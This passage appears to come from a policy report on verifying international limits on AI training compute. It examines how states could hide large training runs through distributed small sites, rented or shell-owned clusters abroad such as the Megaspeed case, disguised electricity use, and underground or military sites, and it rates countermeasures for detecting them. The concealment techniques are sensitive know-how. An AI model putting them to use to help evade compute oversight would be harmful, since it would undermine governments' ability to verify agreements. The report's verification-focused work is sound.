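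A state's secret program would be distributed, but Kryś and colleagues worry about both distributed and decentralized training. Either could make training harder to detect and help developers split a run to stay below a reporting limit. Decentralized projects could also spread advanced capabilities to more people and leave no single operator whom a government could order to stop. This would complicate an agreement between states, since a government might fail to declare a training run it did not know about.

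The methods still require chips, and Kryś and colleagues expect export controls and other limits on compute to remain useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic, warning that frontier training could become less physically visible within a decade if distributed training continues to scale. The two views are compatible if verifiers shift their attention from large buildings to chips.

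### What a verifier could still find

Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kW, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers. That is too little to stand out in an ordinary commercial building. Internet traffic is not much more revealing. Encryption hides the content, and Rahman calculates that a run above 10^25 FLOP needs less than 40 megabits per second at each site, compared with an average US download speed of 310. Cloud companies have more of a record of rented machines, because they bill for data transfers. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports that these fees can exceed the cost of the machines. A state that owned its sites would avoid such bills.

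Rahman rated six possible countermeasures. The ratings are judgments, not measured detection rates.

| Countermeasure | Against companies and other non-state groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Memory limit for unregistered sites | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
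| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Caps on connection speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

Training across small sites is inefficient, which makes a chip registry somewhat more useful. Rahman estimates that 10^25 FLOP costs about three times as much this way as in one cluster, so a developer would have more hardware to hide. Even so, the 34 sites would need only about 540 H100e in total, less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled into China. A 10^26 run would need 75,000 H100e, which is over a tenth of that estimate and would be much harder to hide from a registry. Because new methods can mix chip types, a state could also combine registered chips with old ones that no registry covers.

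The draft treaty measures a site only by its computing speed. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site that uses them can hold a large model without having to register. Rahman proposes adding a memory limit, so that any site with more than 1,280 GB of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s, would also have to register. The limit would reduce the largest model that fits at an unregistered site from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. A developer would then need about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and the cost of reaching 10^25 FLOP would rise by about half.

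More sites mean more installers, landlords and repair staff who might talk. If each site has an independent chance q of exposure each month, the chance that at least one of N sites is exposed within m months is:

1 − (1 − q)^(N × m)

If each site had a 0.1 percent chance per month of exposing the program, a figure invented for illustration, a two-year run would have about a 5 percent chance of exposure with two sites and 56 percent with 34. With 4,706 sites, exposure would be almost certain. Finishing the run sooner would not help much, because the state would need more sites to do the same computing in less time.

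The real risks of exposure at each site would not be independent, and they could be far lower for a state. Loyal staff at guarded sites may never talk, and local technicians may not know what the chips are for. Rahman rates whistleblower programs low against states partly because one country's program cannot easily reach insiders in another country's secret project. But one person in the central purchasing office could expose every site at once.

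Financial records have a similar limitation. A private company would struggle to hide $441 million of spending on AI hardware from auditors, but a government can hide it in a military budget. The $1.6 million needed to pass 10^24 FLOP would attract little attention whether a company or a government spent it.

Challenge inspections work only if inspectors have other information about where to go. Rahman cites the nuclear inspections between the United States and Russia, which took place 18 times a year. At that rate, inspectors choosing among thousands of ordinary buildings would have almost no chance of finding a hidden site by luck.

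Inspectors who find a small site may struggle to prove a violation, because a site below the registration limit is legal on its own. They would have to show that it belongs to a larger network. The best evidence may be the model itself, since every site holds a complete copy in the simpler forms of DiLoCo. Inspectors would also need to visit all the suspected sites at the same time, because with methods like Decoupled DiLoCo the rest of the network could keep training after losing one.

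## Clusters hosted abroad and owned through shell companies

A state can also train a secret model on chips that never enter its territory. Inspectors could account for every chip and visit every data center in the country and find nothing wrong, because the cluster would be in another country and might belong, on paper, to someone else.

The quickest way to train a model on a cluster abroad is to rent from a foreign cloud company. The customer uses the company's chips remotely and can leave when the run ends. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 90-day run on 13,000 H100s considered earlier would cost about $56 million, compared with roughly $400 million to buy the chips. But the provider would have a contract, payment records and some knowledge of its customer.

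A state that wants control over the hardware and staff can instead build a data center in a third country through a subsidiary. This costs more and leaves local traces, such as building permits and import papers. The state can also buy or rent through a company whose real owner is hidden, but then it has to trust the middlemen, any of whom could become a witness.

### When lawful use becomes concealment

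Chinese companies already use a lot of compute abroad, mostly for ordinary commercial reasons. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that in December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Those chips have about as much computing power as 34,000 H100s and could exceed 10^26 FLOP in five weeks. In May 2026, Carnegie described such arrangements as "not clandestine or illicit" under US law at the time.

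Buying chips for an overseas subsidiary was more restricted. BIS (2026) said in its May 31 guidance that sellers need a license if the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, wherever the buyer is. A BIS spokesperson said this requirement dated from 2023 (Quartz, 2026). It was unclear whether subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia had obtained Blackwell chips without licenses in the meantime.

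Export law does not determine what would count as undeclared under an agreement. Suppose a US–China agreement required each country to declare only the clusters on its own territory. Neither China nor Japan would have to declare a cluster in Japan, so a Chinese company could train a model of any size there without breaking the agreement.

An agreement therefore has to cover compute that a state or its companies control or use abroad. A deal like Tencent's would be allowed if China declared it and the work met the rules. The compute would count as undeclared if it passed the reporting threshold and China failed to report it, even if the Japanese provider knew who the customer was. A shell company makes such an omission harder to discover, but harder to explain as a mistake. A government could claim not to know what a private company did abroad, so the agreement would need to make each state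 responsible for its companies.

### How much compute Chinese companies rent

Nobody knows how much foreign compute Chinese companies use. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, May 22, 2026) estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The range is wide because its two ends measure different things.

The upper figure is an estimate of all the compute that anyone could rent, so Chinese companies could rent that much only if no other customer rented any. King started from about 20 million H100e of American-designed chips sold from 2022 through 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services left about 16 million, and subtracting the capacity that US frontier developers use left about 11 million. Further deductions brought the total to 9 million.

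The lower figure is the sum of the rentals described in news reports and company statements. It omits unreported deals but may include some capacity that was not yet running. Cloud companies do not publish what they rent to Chinese customers, and as far as King knows, they do not tell the US government either.

King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000 if the reports are accurate, and cites a simulation by analysts at the newsletter ChinaTalk that gave about 1 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* separately estimates China's compute at about 2.8 million H100e, based on demand. Its author admits to a lot of guesswork, but the top of King's range, 9 million, is more than three times that estimate and so is implausible as an estimate of actual use.

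Even 670,000 H100e would be enough for about 50 clusters of 13,000 H100s each. That total is also close to Epoch AI's median estimate of the compute smuggled into China, so a verifier who tracked only chips entering the country could miss about as much Chinese compute as they found. Most of the rented capacity presumably serves legitimate customers, and a secret training run would be a small part of it.

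### The US rule of November 2026

Since November 19, 2026, the United States has required a license for advanced AI chips going to overseas data centers that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop customers from using remote access to get around limits on shipping chips.

According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the rule covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a country, anywhere in the world. It applies when the seller has "knowledge" that the chips will serve companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Chinese company therefore cannot avoid the rule simply by signing through a subsidiary in Singapore.

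The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a BIS measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) equates 790 million units with roughly 50,000 H100s, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. A cluster of that size would need more than four years to reach 10^26 FLOP, five months to reach 10^25, and 15 days to reach the draft treaty's ban at 10^24.

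A customer could also rent slightly less than the threshold at each of 18 data centers and have 13,000 H100s in total. The rule adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which are networked to work as a unified whole. But if 18 unrelated providers each hosted one part of a training run, they might not know that the customer had connected the parts over the internet.

Companies already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", so the main penalty is losing access to new chips.

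It is too early to measure the rule's effect on Chinese developers. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, written after visits to Moonshot and several other prominent Chinese AI companies, reported that compute shortages were already holding back Chinese AI before the rule appeared. Losing access to overseas data centers would presumably make those shortages worse.

The license applications should help the US government learn which foreign data centers serve large Chinese customers. A verifier could check China's declarations against a list of those data centers. The rule gives China no similar information about American clusters abroad, so China would need its own way to check on them.

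### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is the clearest example of how hard it is to establish who really uses a foreign cluster. Epoch AI could not account for about 50,000 of the chips the company imported.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described the history of the investigation in a joint statement on November 16. Commerce began investigating in 2024. In June 2025, its agents inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month. The Justice Department has since taken the lead in a criminal investigation, but the statement announced no charges against Megaspeed.

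On November 23, the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. US suppliers now need a license to sell to them, and officials will normally refuse it. One of the six is Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The official reason is a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department did not find that they had diverted any.

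Reuters then examined internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, covering $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware (*Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier*, republished by AsiaOne, 2026). In one entry, Apex ordered computing power from 440 Blackwell systems for $1.52 billion. The price of about $3.5 million per system suggests that these were full racks such as the GB200 NVL72, which Megaspeed advertises. If so, the order would provide as much computing power as about 72,000 H100s, enough to exceed 10^26 FLOP in 16 days.

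The records do not identify the final users, confirm that Chinese companies used the chips remotely, or show any hardware reaching China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (CNA, 2026). Alibaba says Apex "never diverted" restricted chips and plans to contest the listing, according to *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026). The US and Singaporean investigations were still open in late November, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026).

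The records fit both chip smuggling and the open rental of computing power abroad. US investigators have to distinguish the two because export law treated them differently. Under an agreement that covered foreign compute, a verifier would have to show that a Chinese company controlled or used a large cluster that China had not declared, but would not need to prove that any chip entered China.

### Tracing a cluster to its user

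An investigator who finds a large cluster in a third country has to work out who owns, controls and uses it. In January 2025, BIS noted that separate parties can own a data center, guard it, own its chips, control logins and do the computing.

Cloud companies can start by checking a customer's registration, bank account and parent company, and by asking large customers what they plan to compute. Under a January 2026 rule, BIS requires certain applicants for chip export licenses to screen remote users and list those who are in China or several other countries, or whose ultimate parent company is there. But these checks identify only the customer who signs the contract, and that customer may resell the access or lend its login to someone else. A provider may also not look very hard at large customers, because it earns money from them. Monitoring the workload could reveal that a customer is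 training a model, but not who the model is for.

The next step is to look for the beneficial owner, the person or organization that ultimately owns or controls the customer. Company registers often don't identify this owner. According to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), another Singapore company, Swiftdata, owns all of Megaspeed. Only two people, both Singapore citizens, appear as officers of either company, and Swiftdata shares an address with one of them. These facts don't establish who makes the decisions, though none of them is illegal or even unusual.

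Job titles can be equally unhelpful. According to media reports, Huang left her post as managing director in 2023, yet US agents interviewed her as chief executive in 2025, and Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, 2026) reports that corporate records connect Megaspeed to past Chinese state investment. Past investment is a reason to investigate further, but it does not prove that the Chinese government controls the company now.

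Tracing a company's financing can reveal relationships that ownership records miss. Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, which raises the question of who paid. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) gives part of the answer, drawn from Malaysian corporate records. In June 2024, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged equipment to Apex as security for its contractual obligations. Reuters also reported that Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity.

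But large customers often pay in advance, so these payments are also consistent with an ordinary rental. Transfers within a group of companies also make payments harder to interpret. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) describes about $300 million in cloud agreements between Megaspeed's own Singaporean and Malaysian subsidiaries. A government could make its payments much harder to trace by using banks in countries that do not share records.

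Leases and electricity contracts give inspectors an address where they can count chips and read serial numbers. But many data centers rent space to several tenants, who may sublet it. Contracts signed before an agreement begins are a particular problem, because a front company could hand over the chips years later without any new purchase that might attract attention. Carnegie reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years.

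Investigators can also ask who operates the site, since the operator employs the technicians and decides who can log in. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, searched public sources for information on 775 data center projects outside the United States and could not identify an operator for 53 percent. An intelligence service would identify more operators, but an operator may give a tenant full control of the machines and know little about what the tenant does with them.

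Internet traffic is a final clue. It would be suspicious if most of a cluster's users connected from Beijing when the customer was Singaporean and had no business in China. A careful state would route the connections through other countries or send its engineers to work at the site, where they could bring the training data and take away the finished model on storage drives. Traffic from China would also be weak evidence, because many legitimate customers are there.

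### Host states outside the agreement

Even a successful trace may lead to a country where the verifier has no rights. If the United States and China signed an agreement and Malaysia did not, Malaysia would have no duty to declare a Chinese cluster on its territory or to admit inspectors. The cluster could violate the agreement without breaking any Malaysian law.

In the Megaspeed case, Singapore's officials took part in the US inspection in 2025, and its police are investigating "suspected breaches of our domestic laws". But Singapore does not enforce "unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", AsiaOne reports. A verifier would depend on the same kind of voluntary help, which a country that earns a lot from hosting data centers might be slow to give.

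A state has some power over a cluster abroad, even without the host government's cooperation, if one of its own companies operates it. International law allows states to regulate their citizens and companies abroad, so the United States could order an American cloud company in Malaysia to identify its customers, keep records and report large training runs. Both the United States and China already have laws that compel their companies to hand over data stored in other countries.

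Richardson and colleagues estimated how far this would reach. American companies operate 18 percent of the 775 projects, but these account for 48 percent of total investment, a rough measure of computing capacity. Among projects described as having AI uses, the American share of investment is 56 percent. Projects operated by Chinese companies account for about 5 percent of total investment, although this is probably an underestimate. The data end in 2024 and include planned projects, so the shares may have changed considerably.

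The United States could not count on detecting half of all hidden Chinese clusters abroad, because China could choose where to put them and would avoid American operators. It could use a Chinese company, which would answer to the cheating government, or a local one that answered to neither side. Jurisdiction over American operators would still help, because it would rule out many of the largest and most convenient data centers.

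China would have a harder time checking on the United States. An American cluster abroad could blend in with the many foreign data centers that American companies already run, and China has legal authority over few of the operators. The agreement would have to require each government to declare its companies' foreign clusters and give the other side's inspectors access to them. If inspections also needed the host country's permission, the operator could make that permission a condition of building there.

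The parties to an agreement could put pressure on the remaining host countries by refusing to supply chips to any country that did not register its clusters and admit inspectors. The November rule already applies to American chips in countries that never agreed to it. A country that wanted new chips would have a strong reason to cooperate, but one that already had enough for a secret training run could refuse for as long as those chips remained useful.

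## Electricity use as a sign of hidden compute

A cluster's chips need electricity, even though shell companies and false shipping papers can hide who owns it. Generating that power and delivering it to the site usually leaves records and visible equipment. How much a verifier can learn from them depends mostly on the size of the cluster and who keeps the records.

### From one chip to a whole site

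An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 MW. The rest of the site roughly doubles that. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe how Meta plans the power supply of its AI data centers, and their figures allow a step-by-step estimate:

- Racks: Meta allows 17.7 kW for a rack of 16 H100s, because the processors, memory and fans around the chips also use power. That is 1.11 kW per chip, or 111 MW for 100,000.
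- Network and support: a budget of 150 MW serves 108,000 H100s once it also covers network switches, storage and ordinary servers. That is 1.39 kW per chip, or 139 MW for 100,000.
- Cooling: for every 2.7 MW of computing equipment, Meta sets aside another 0.3 MW for cooling and other machinery, which adds 11 percent.

*AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) puts the power draw of an earlier Meta cluster of 24,000 H100s at 30 MW before cooling, which scales to 125 MW for 100,000 H100s. About 130 MW is therefore a fair figure for the equipment, and cooling raises the total to 144 MW. Servers use 60 to 90 percent of a data center's electricity, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (Krajacic, Pierrou et al., 2026), so a less efficient site where they use 60 percent would need 217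 MW.

Nvidia's newer GB200 draws more power per chip but does far more computation. Meta fits 86,000 of them into the same 150 MW by capping each at 960 watts, 80 percent of its maximum, which slows them only slightly. One GB200 has the computing power of about 2.3 H100s, so 44,000 of them match 100,000 H100s and draw about 85 MW, including cooling.

The table applies these figures to the clusters considered earlier. The number of homes is based on Scher and Thiergart, who compare the 6 MW needed for 5,000 H100s to the power used by about 5,500 US homes.

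| Cluster | Training limit it could pass | Power with H100s | Power with GB200s | US homes using as much as the H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 H100e | 10^24 FLOP in 90 days | 0.19 MW | 0.11 MW | 170 |
| 1,300 H100e | 10^25 FLOP in 90 days | 1.9 MW | 1.1 MW | 1,700 |
| 13,000 H100e | 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 19 MW | 11 MW | 17,000 |
| 100,000 H100e | 10^26 FLOP in 12 days | 144 MW | 85 MW | 130,000 |

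The largest cluster would use as much electricity as all the homes in a city of about 300,000 people. It would need about a third as much power as a mid-sized aluminum smelter, which draws around 400 MW to produce 250,000 tonnes a year. No local utility could overlook a new customer of that size. The smallest cluster would draw about as much as a supermarket.

Even the largest cluster is too small to detect in national electricity totals. Its 144 MW is 0.03 percent of average US use, which is about 490 GW, and China uses more than twice as much as the United States. Power lines lose roughly 5 percent of US electricity, or 25 GW, and Ardestani and colleagues note that US generating capacity grew by 41 GW between 2023 and 2024. A verifier therefore needs electricity records for individual places.

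### Who holds the records

Several kinds of data could reveal a large new user of electricity.

| Evidence | Who holds it | How detailed it is | Could the state falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection requests | Utilities and grid operators | Each site, often years ahead | Yes, by naming another user or purpose |
| Substations and power lines | Anyone with satellite images | Each site, but only its capacity | Hard to hide, easy to explain away |
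| Customer meters | Utilities | Each site, usually every 15 to 30 minutes | Yes, if it controls the utility |
| High-speed grid recorders | Transmission companies | Fractions of a second, at selected points | Yes, unless the verifier owns the recorder |
| Generation and fuel statistics | Government agencies | Monthly or yearly, by region or plant | Yes |
| Night-time lights | Anyone with satellite images | Each district | Hard to fake, but chips emit no light |

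Connection requests could be the most informative, because they come before construction and describe the customer's plans. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's grids, has been pressing for more detail in them to prevent blackouts. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert from May, advises grid planners to ask each large computing site for its minimum and maximum demand, its growth schedule, how fast its demand can change, and any generators on the site. It also advises them to ask what the site is for, treating AI training and inference as separate uses, and to conduct a new review if a crypto mine or data warehouse becomes an AI training site.

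For now this is only advice. Companies had to report their progress to NERC but face no penalty for doing nothing, and an earlier survey found that most lacked adequate procedures for such customers. NERC planned to write binding standards by the end of 2026, which could apply from 2027 if federal regulators approve them, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*.

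NERC also wants to register computing sites of 20 MW or more. A cluster of 13,000 H100s would use 19 MW, just under the threshold, and an equivalent cluster of GB200s would use only 11 MW. A register meant to prevent blackouts can reasonably omit sites of this size, but a verifier would need a lower threshold.

Requests to connect to the grid also overstate what companies will build. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that large customers had asked to connect more than 108 GW to the Texas grid, and they consider the total unrealistic because developers file duplicate requests in several places. A hidden project's request could be mistaken for a speculative one.

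A substation is better evidence that a site uses a lot of power. The 175-megawatt substation at Tarmiya helped inspectors see that Iraq had built something important there, but they could not tell from it what the building was for. The same capacity would supply 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes estimates of data centers' power and compute made from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. For a secret site, a verifier would probably have only the images.

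*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests obtaining the finer data by acquiring grid records through espionage or by placing devices that measure activity on the grid. It also proposes converting a site's electricity use into FLOP. On this report's earlier assumptions, an H100 site performs about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP per megawatt-hour, so a 10^26 FLOP run would take about 40,000 MWh, compared with about 24,000 MWh at a GB200 site. An analyst who did not know which of these chips a site used could misjudge its compute by a factor of about 1.7. Wasil and colleagues accept that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations.

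Wasil and colleagues cite economists who compared China's electricity use with its reported GDP growth and suspected that the growth figures were too high. That method works when a discrepancy affects the whole economy. The 40,000 MWh needed for a secret training run equals about five minutes of US electricity use, so a government could hide it in its estimate of line losses.

### The rhythm of a training run

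Because training chips work in lockstep, the drops in power when they exchange results add up across the whole site. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* shows how large the resulting swings could be:

swing per chip = (full power − idle power) ÷ power supply efficiency = (700 W − 100 W) ÷ 0.9 = 667 W

At that rate, *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates a power swing of 67 MW for 100,000 H100s. This is close to a worst case, since it assumes every chip goes from full power to idle at once.

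Measurements support the general pattern. *EasyRider* (2026) shows an H100's power falling by 80 percent almost instantly when communication begins. Meta reported fluctuations "on the order of tens of megawatts" while training Llama 3, and data from Google show swings of about 15 MW at an AI data center, compared with 1.5 MW at an ordinary cloud site. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, who collected both examples, explain that cloud customers run unrelated jobs whose fluctuations largely cancel out. Power use also usually fluctuates less during inference than during training, although serving the newest models across many linked machines narrows the difference.

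Krajacic and colleagues put the main rhythm at one cycle every 1 to 20 seconds. *EnThM* (2026) describes a customer meter that reports every 15 minutes. Such a meter averages over at least 45 cycles, so it records a nearly constant load. Detecting the rhythm requires a high-speed recorder. NERC's alert recommends installing these recorders to analyze faults, but a verifier would also need access to the data.

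In principle, the recorder does not need to be at the site, because load swings spread through the grid. Krajacic and colleagues calculate that these swings can grow much larger if their rhythm matches one of the grid's natural frequencies. Engineers already have methods for tracing such oscillations to a source. However, Krajacic and colleagues wanted to prevent instability and treated the data centers' locations as known, so their work does not show that anyone could find a hidden cluster this way. The verifier would also need recorders on the suspected state's grid or on one connected to it.

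The bigger problem is that honest operators are removing the pattern to protect the grid. *EasyRider* uses batteries in each rack to spread the sudden drop over tens of seconds. xAI installed large Tesla batteries at its Colossus site in Memphis. Meta instead runs meaningless calculations whenever the real work pauses. Ardestani and colleagues report that this completely removed the training pulses from a large cluster's power draw and slowed training by less than 3 percent.

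That is a far smaller burden than the disguise in the simulations of building-level monitoring described earlier, which raised the compute needed by at least 93 percent. The two results are not directly comparable, because Meta wanted to protect equipment and did not test whether a sensitive detector could still find traces of the rhythm. But a smooth load is no longer evidence that a site isn't training a model, and smoothing is not suspicious in itself.

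A state can also put a cluster beside another heavy user of electricity. Arc furnaces and smelters have caused grid oscillations for decades, so their fluctuations could mask those of a cluster. A cluster of 13,000 H100s, drawing 19 MW, would add about 5 percent to the demand of the smelter in the earlier comparison. A state could also replace the ordinary servers in an existing data center, which would require no new grid connection. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide have more than 10 MW of capacity. Cankaya (2024), in *Are you secretly training AI?*, argues that a state could mask a single sign such as power use, but that several signs together should still reveal large training sites. The argument is theoretical and concerns large operations, so it is less reassuring about a cluster of 13,000 chips.

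### Power generated on the site

A cluster with its own power plant may never appear in a utility's records. Each kind of plant leaves different evidence.

Gas turbines generating 19 MW at 40 percent efficiency burn about 110,000 cubic meters of natural gas a day, so the site needs a pipeline or constant deliveries. The gas supplier then has records similar to those the electricity company would have had, and the turbine order may leave another trace.

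Hydroelectric plants need no fuel, and their output varies with rainfall. A government could take 19 MW from a large dam before the power reached the public grid and report slightly lower generation. That is less than 0.1 percent of the 22,500 MW capacity of China's Three Gorges Dam. A large nuclear reactor produces about 1,000 MW and uses several percent of that to run its own pumps and other equipment, so a cluster inside the plant could pass as part of this use. Wasil and colleagues list placing a data center in a power plant among the ways to evade energy monitoring.

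Scher and Thiergart cite the US Navy as evidence that governments can supply power outside the civilian grid. They count at least 100 naval reactors, with electrical outputs from tens to low hundreds of megawatts. They conclude that secretly supplying hundreds of megawatts to scattered training sites would be difficult but seems feasible.

The number of naval reactors overstates how many could power hidden data centers. Most are in submarines and aircraft carriers on active duty, and much of their power turns propellers instead of generators. A navy could not spare many of them without weakening its fleet. But it has the engineers, fuel and secure sites to build a similar reactor on land, and a single one could supply a 13,000-chip cluster. Building a reactor just to avoid leaving electricity records would be expensive, so this option makes most sense for a state that already has one at a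 closed site.

### Banned Bitcoin mines

China's ban on cryptocurrency mining shows how well people can hide machines that use a lot of power. Bitcoin miners earn new coins by running specialized computers that make enormous numbers of guesses, called hashes. The Chinese government began closing mines in mid-2021 and banned mining entirely that September.

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates each country's share of Bitcoin mining from the internet addresses that miners use. Its estimate of China's share fell to zero in July and August 2021. Rauchs, who led Cambridge's research on digital assets, reported that the US share had risen from 16.8 percent in April to 35.4 percent in August. In *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner*, Mathis (2021) wrote that China's crackdown had "effectively eliminated" mining in the country.

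The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) found that covert operations had made China a major mining country again. According to Forkast, a cryptocurrency news site, China's measured computing power jumped to 30.47 billion billion hashes a second in September 2021, and by January 2022 the country had 21.1 percent of the world total, second only to the United States.

Such a sudden jump suggests that the zero was wrong. Miners could hardly have restarted so many machines within a month, in the same month as the full ban. More likely, many had kept mining and routed their connections through other countries until they felt safe, an explanation reported in South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year*. Cryptonewz's *China’s Global Bitcoin Hashrate Share Leaps up from Zero to Over 21%* quotes Cambridge's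 acknowledgment that its method was "theoretically vulnerable to deliberate obfuscation". But many Chinese mines did close. The Bitcoin network's total computing power, which anyone can estimate without knowing where the machines are, fell by about half between May and early July.

Even the most efficient mining computers of 2021 used about 30 joules per trillion hashes. The September figure therefore implies that banned machines were drawing at least 0.9 GW, as much power as 48 clusters of 13,000 H100s. The machines ran in a country whose government had access to every utility's records. Some local officials may have tolerated the mines, so the mines' survival does not prove that nobody could find them. But a secret AI program would have its government's help, while the miners were breaking their government's rules. Hiding was easier for miners in one respect, because their machines need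 only a slow internet connection and so can be spread out more easily than a training cluster.

Utilities find illegal mines most easily when the miners steal electricity. *Privacy-Preserving Electricity Theft Detection based on Blockchain* (2023) sets out the basic test, which compares the meter on an area's transformer with the meters of all its customers. The utility suspects theft if:

transformer reading > sum of customer meters + normal line losses + margin of error

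It then examines the individual customers. *EnThM* does this by looking for statistical irregularities in their smart meter readings.

As a made-up example, suppose an area uses 50 MW and the utility knows its losses to within 1 percent of that, or 0.5 MW. An unmetered cluster of 1,300 H100s would stand out because it draws 1.9 MW. Across the whole United States, a 1 percent margin would be nearly 5 GW, enough to hide more than 30 clusters of 100,000 H100s, so the test works only with local data. It also cannot expose a mine or cluster that pays its bills, because the utility has a meter reading for that customer and no reason to doubt it. A verifier would have to compare the reading with what the customer claims to do, for example by asking why a warehouse uses as much power at night as during the day.

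### Falling energy use per operation

Electricity use becomes a weaker sign of a given training run as chips become more efficient. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart cited an Epoch AI estimate that computing per watt was rising about 1.6-fold a year. Newer figures from Meta suggest a slower rate of about 1.4-fold a year, since GB200s provide 1.9 times the training performance of H100s for the same power and came out about two years later. At these rates, the power needed to pass a fixed FLOP limit in a given time halves every 18 months to two years.

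Better algorithms further reduce the power needed for a given capability. If each year the compute needed also continues to fall threefold, the power needed falls four- to fivefold. A model that takes an 11 MW cluster of GB200s today would then need about half a megawatt in two years.

So far, the largest AI developers have used these gains to build bigger clusters instead of saving power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that the leading data center grew from 100,000 H100e in mid-2024 to 1.4 million in 2026. A site of that size built from GB200s would draw about 1.2 GW. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes training campuses of 300 MW to 10 GW. A state that wanted to match such sites in secret would have to hide the electricity use of a large city, and it would have to hide more as the leading sites grew. If an agreement stopped that growth by capping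 training runs, a cheater would only have to exceed the cap, which would take less electricity every year.

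## Underground and military sites

Nearly all the electricity a cluster uses turns into heat, and an ordinary data center removes that heat with large cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. A state that wants to hide a cluster can put the chips underground, under the sea or inside a military base.

### An ordinary data center from above

Construction is the easiest stage to follow. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists the steps analysts can see: clearing the land, laying foundations, putting up a steel frame, closing the roof and walls, and installing cooling equipment and a substation. Images taken before the roof goes on can also show where the rows of racks will stand.

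Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish a finished AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images to date a site in Inner Mongolia, China. Land clearing began in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Epoch AI inferred this partly from colored smears on the cooling fans, which appear when the fans are turning because satellites record different colors at slightly different moments. By August 2026, three buildings were running, with an estimated computing capacity of 81,000 H100 equivalents.

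Thermal images can also show whether a site is running. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* describes a drone survey of a 50 MW unit with a reported startup date of October 2025. The cooling units covering its roof were uniformly cold, so it was not yet operating.

The Federation of American Scientists compared images of two sites with their owners' statements. The Emirati company Khazna announced a 100 MW data center in Ajman in October 2024. An image from May 2024 already shows construction yards at the site, though nothing in it identifies the future building. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion around August.

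The other site was xAI's Colossus in Memphis. The local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 MW for one substation. The analyst inferred a similar figure for another substation of the same size, and the utility's later statements broadly confirmed it. Estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. Photographs taken from an airplane also showed 35 gas turbines at the site, although, according to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15.

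### How much outsiders find

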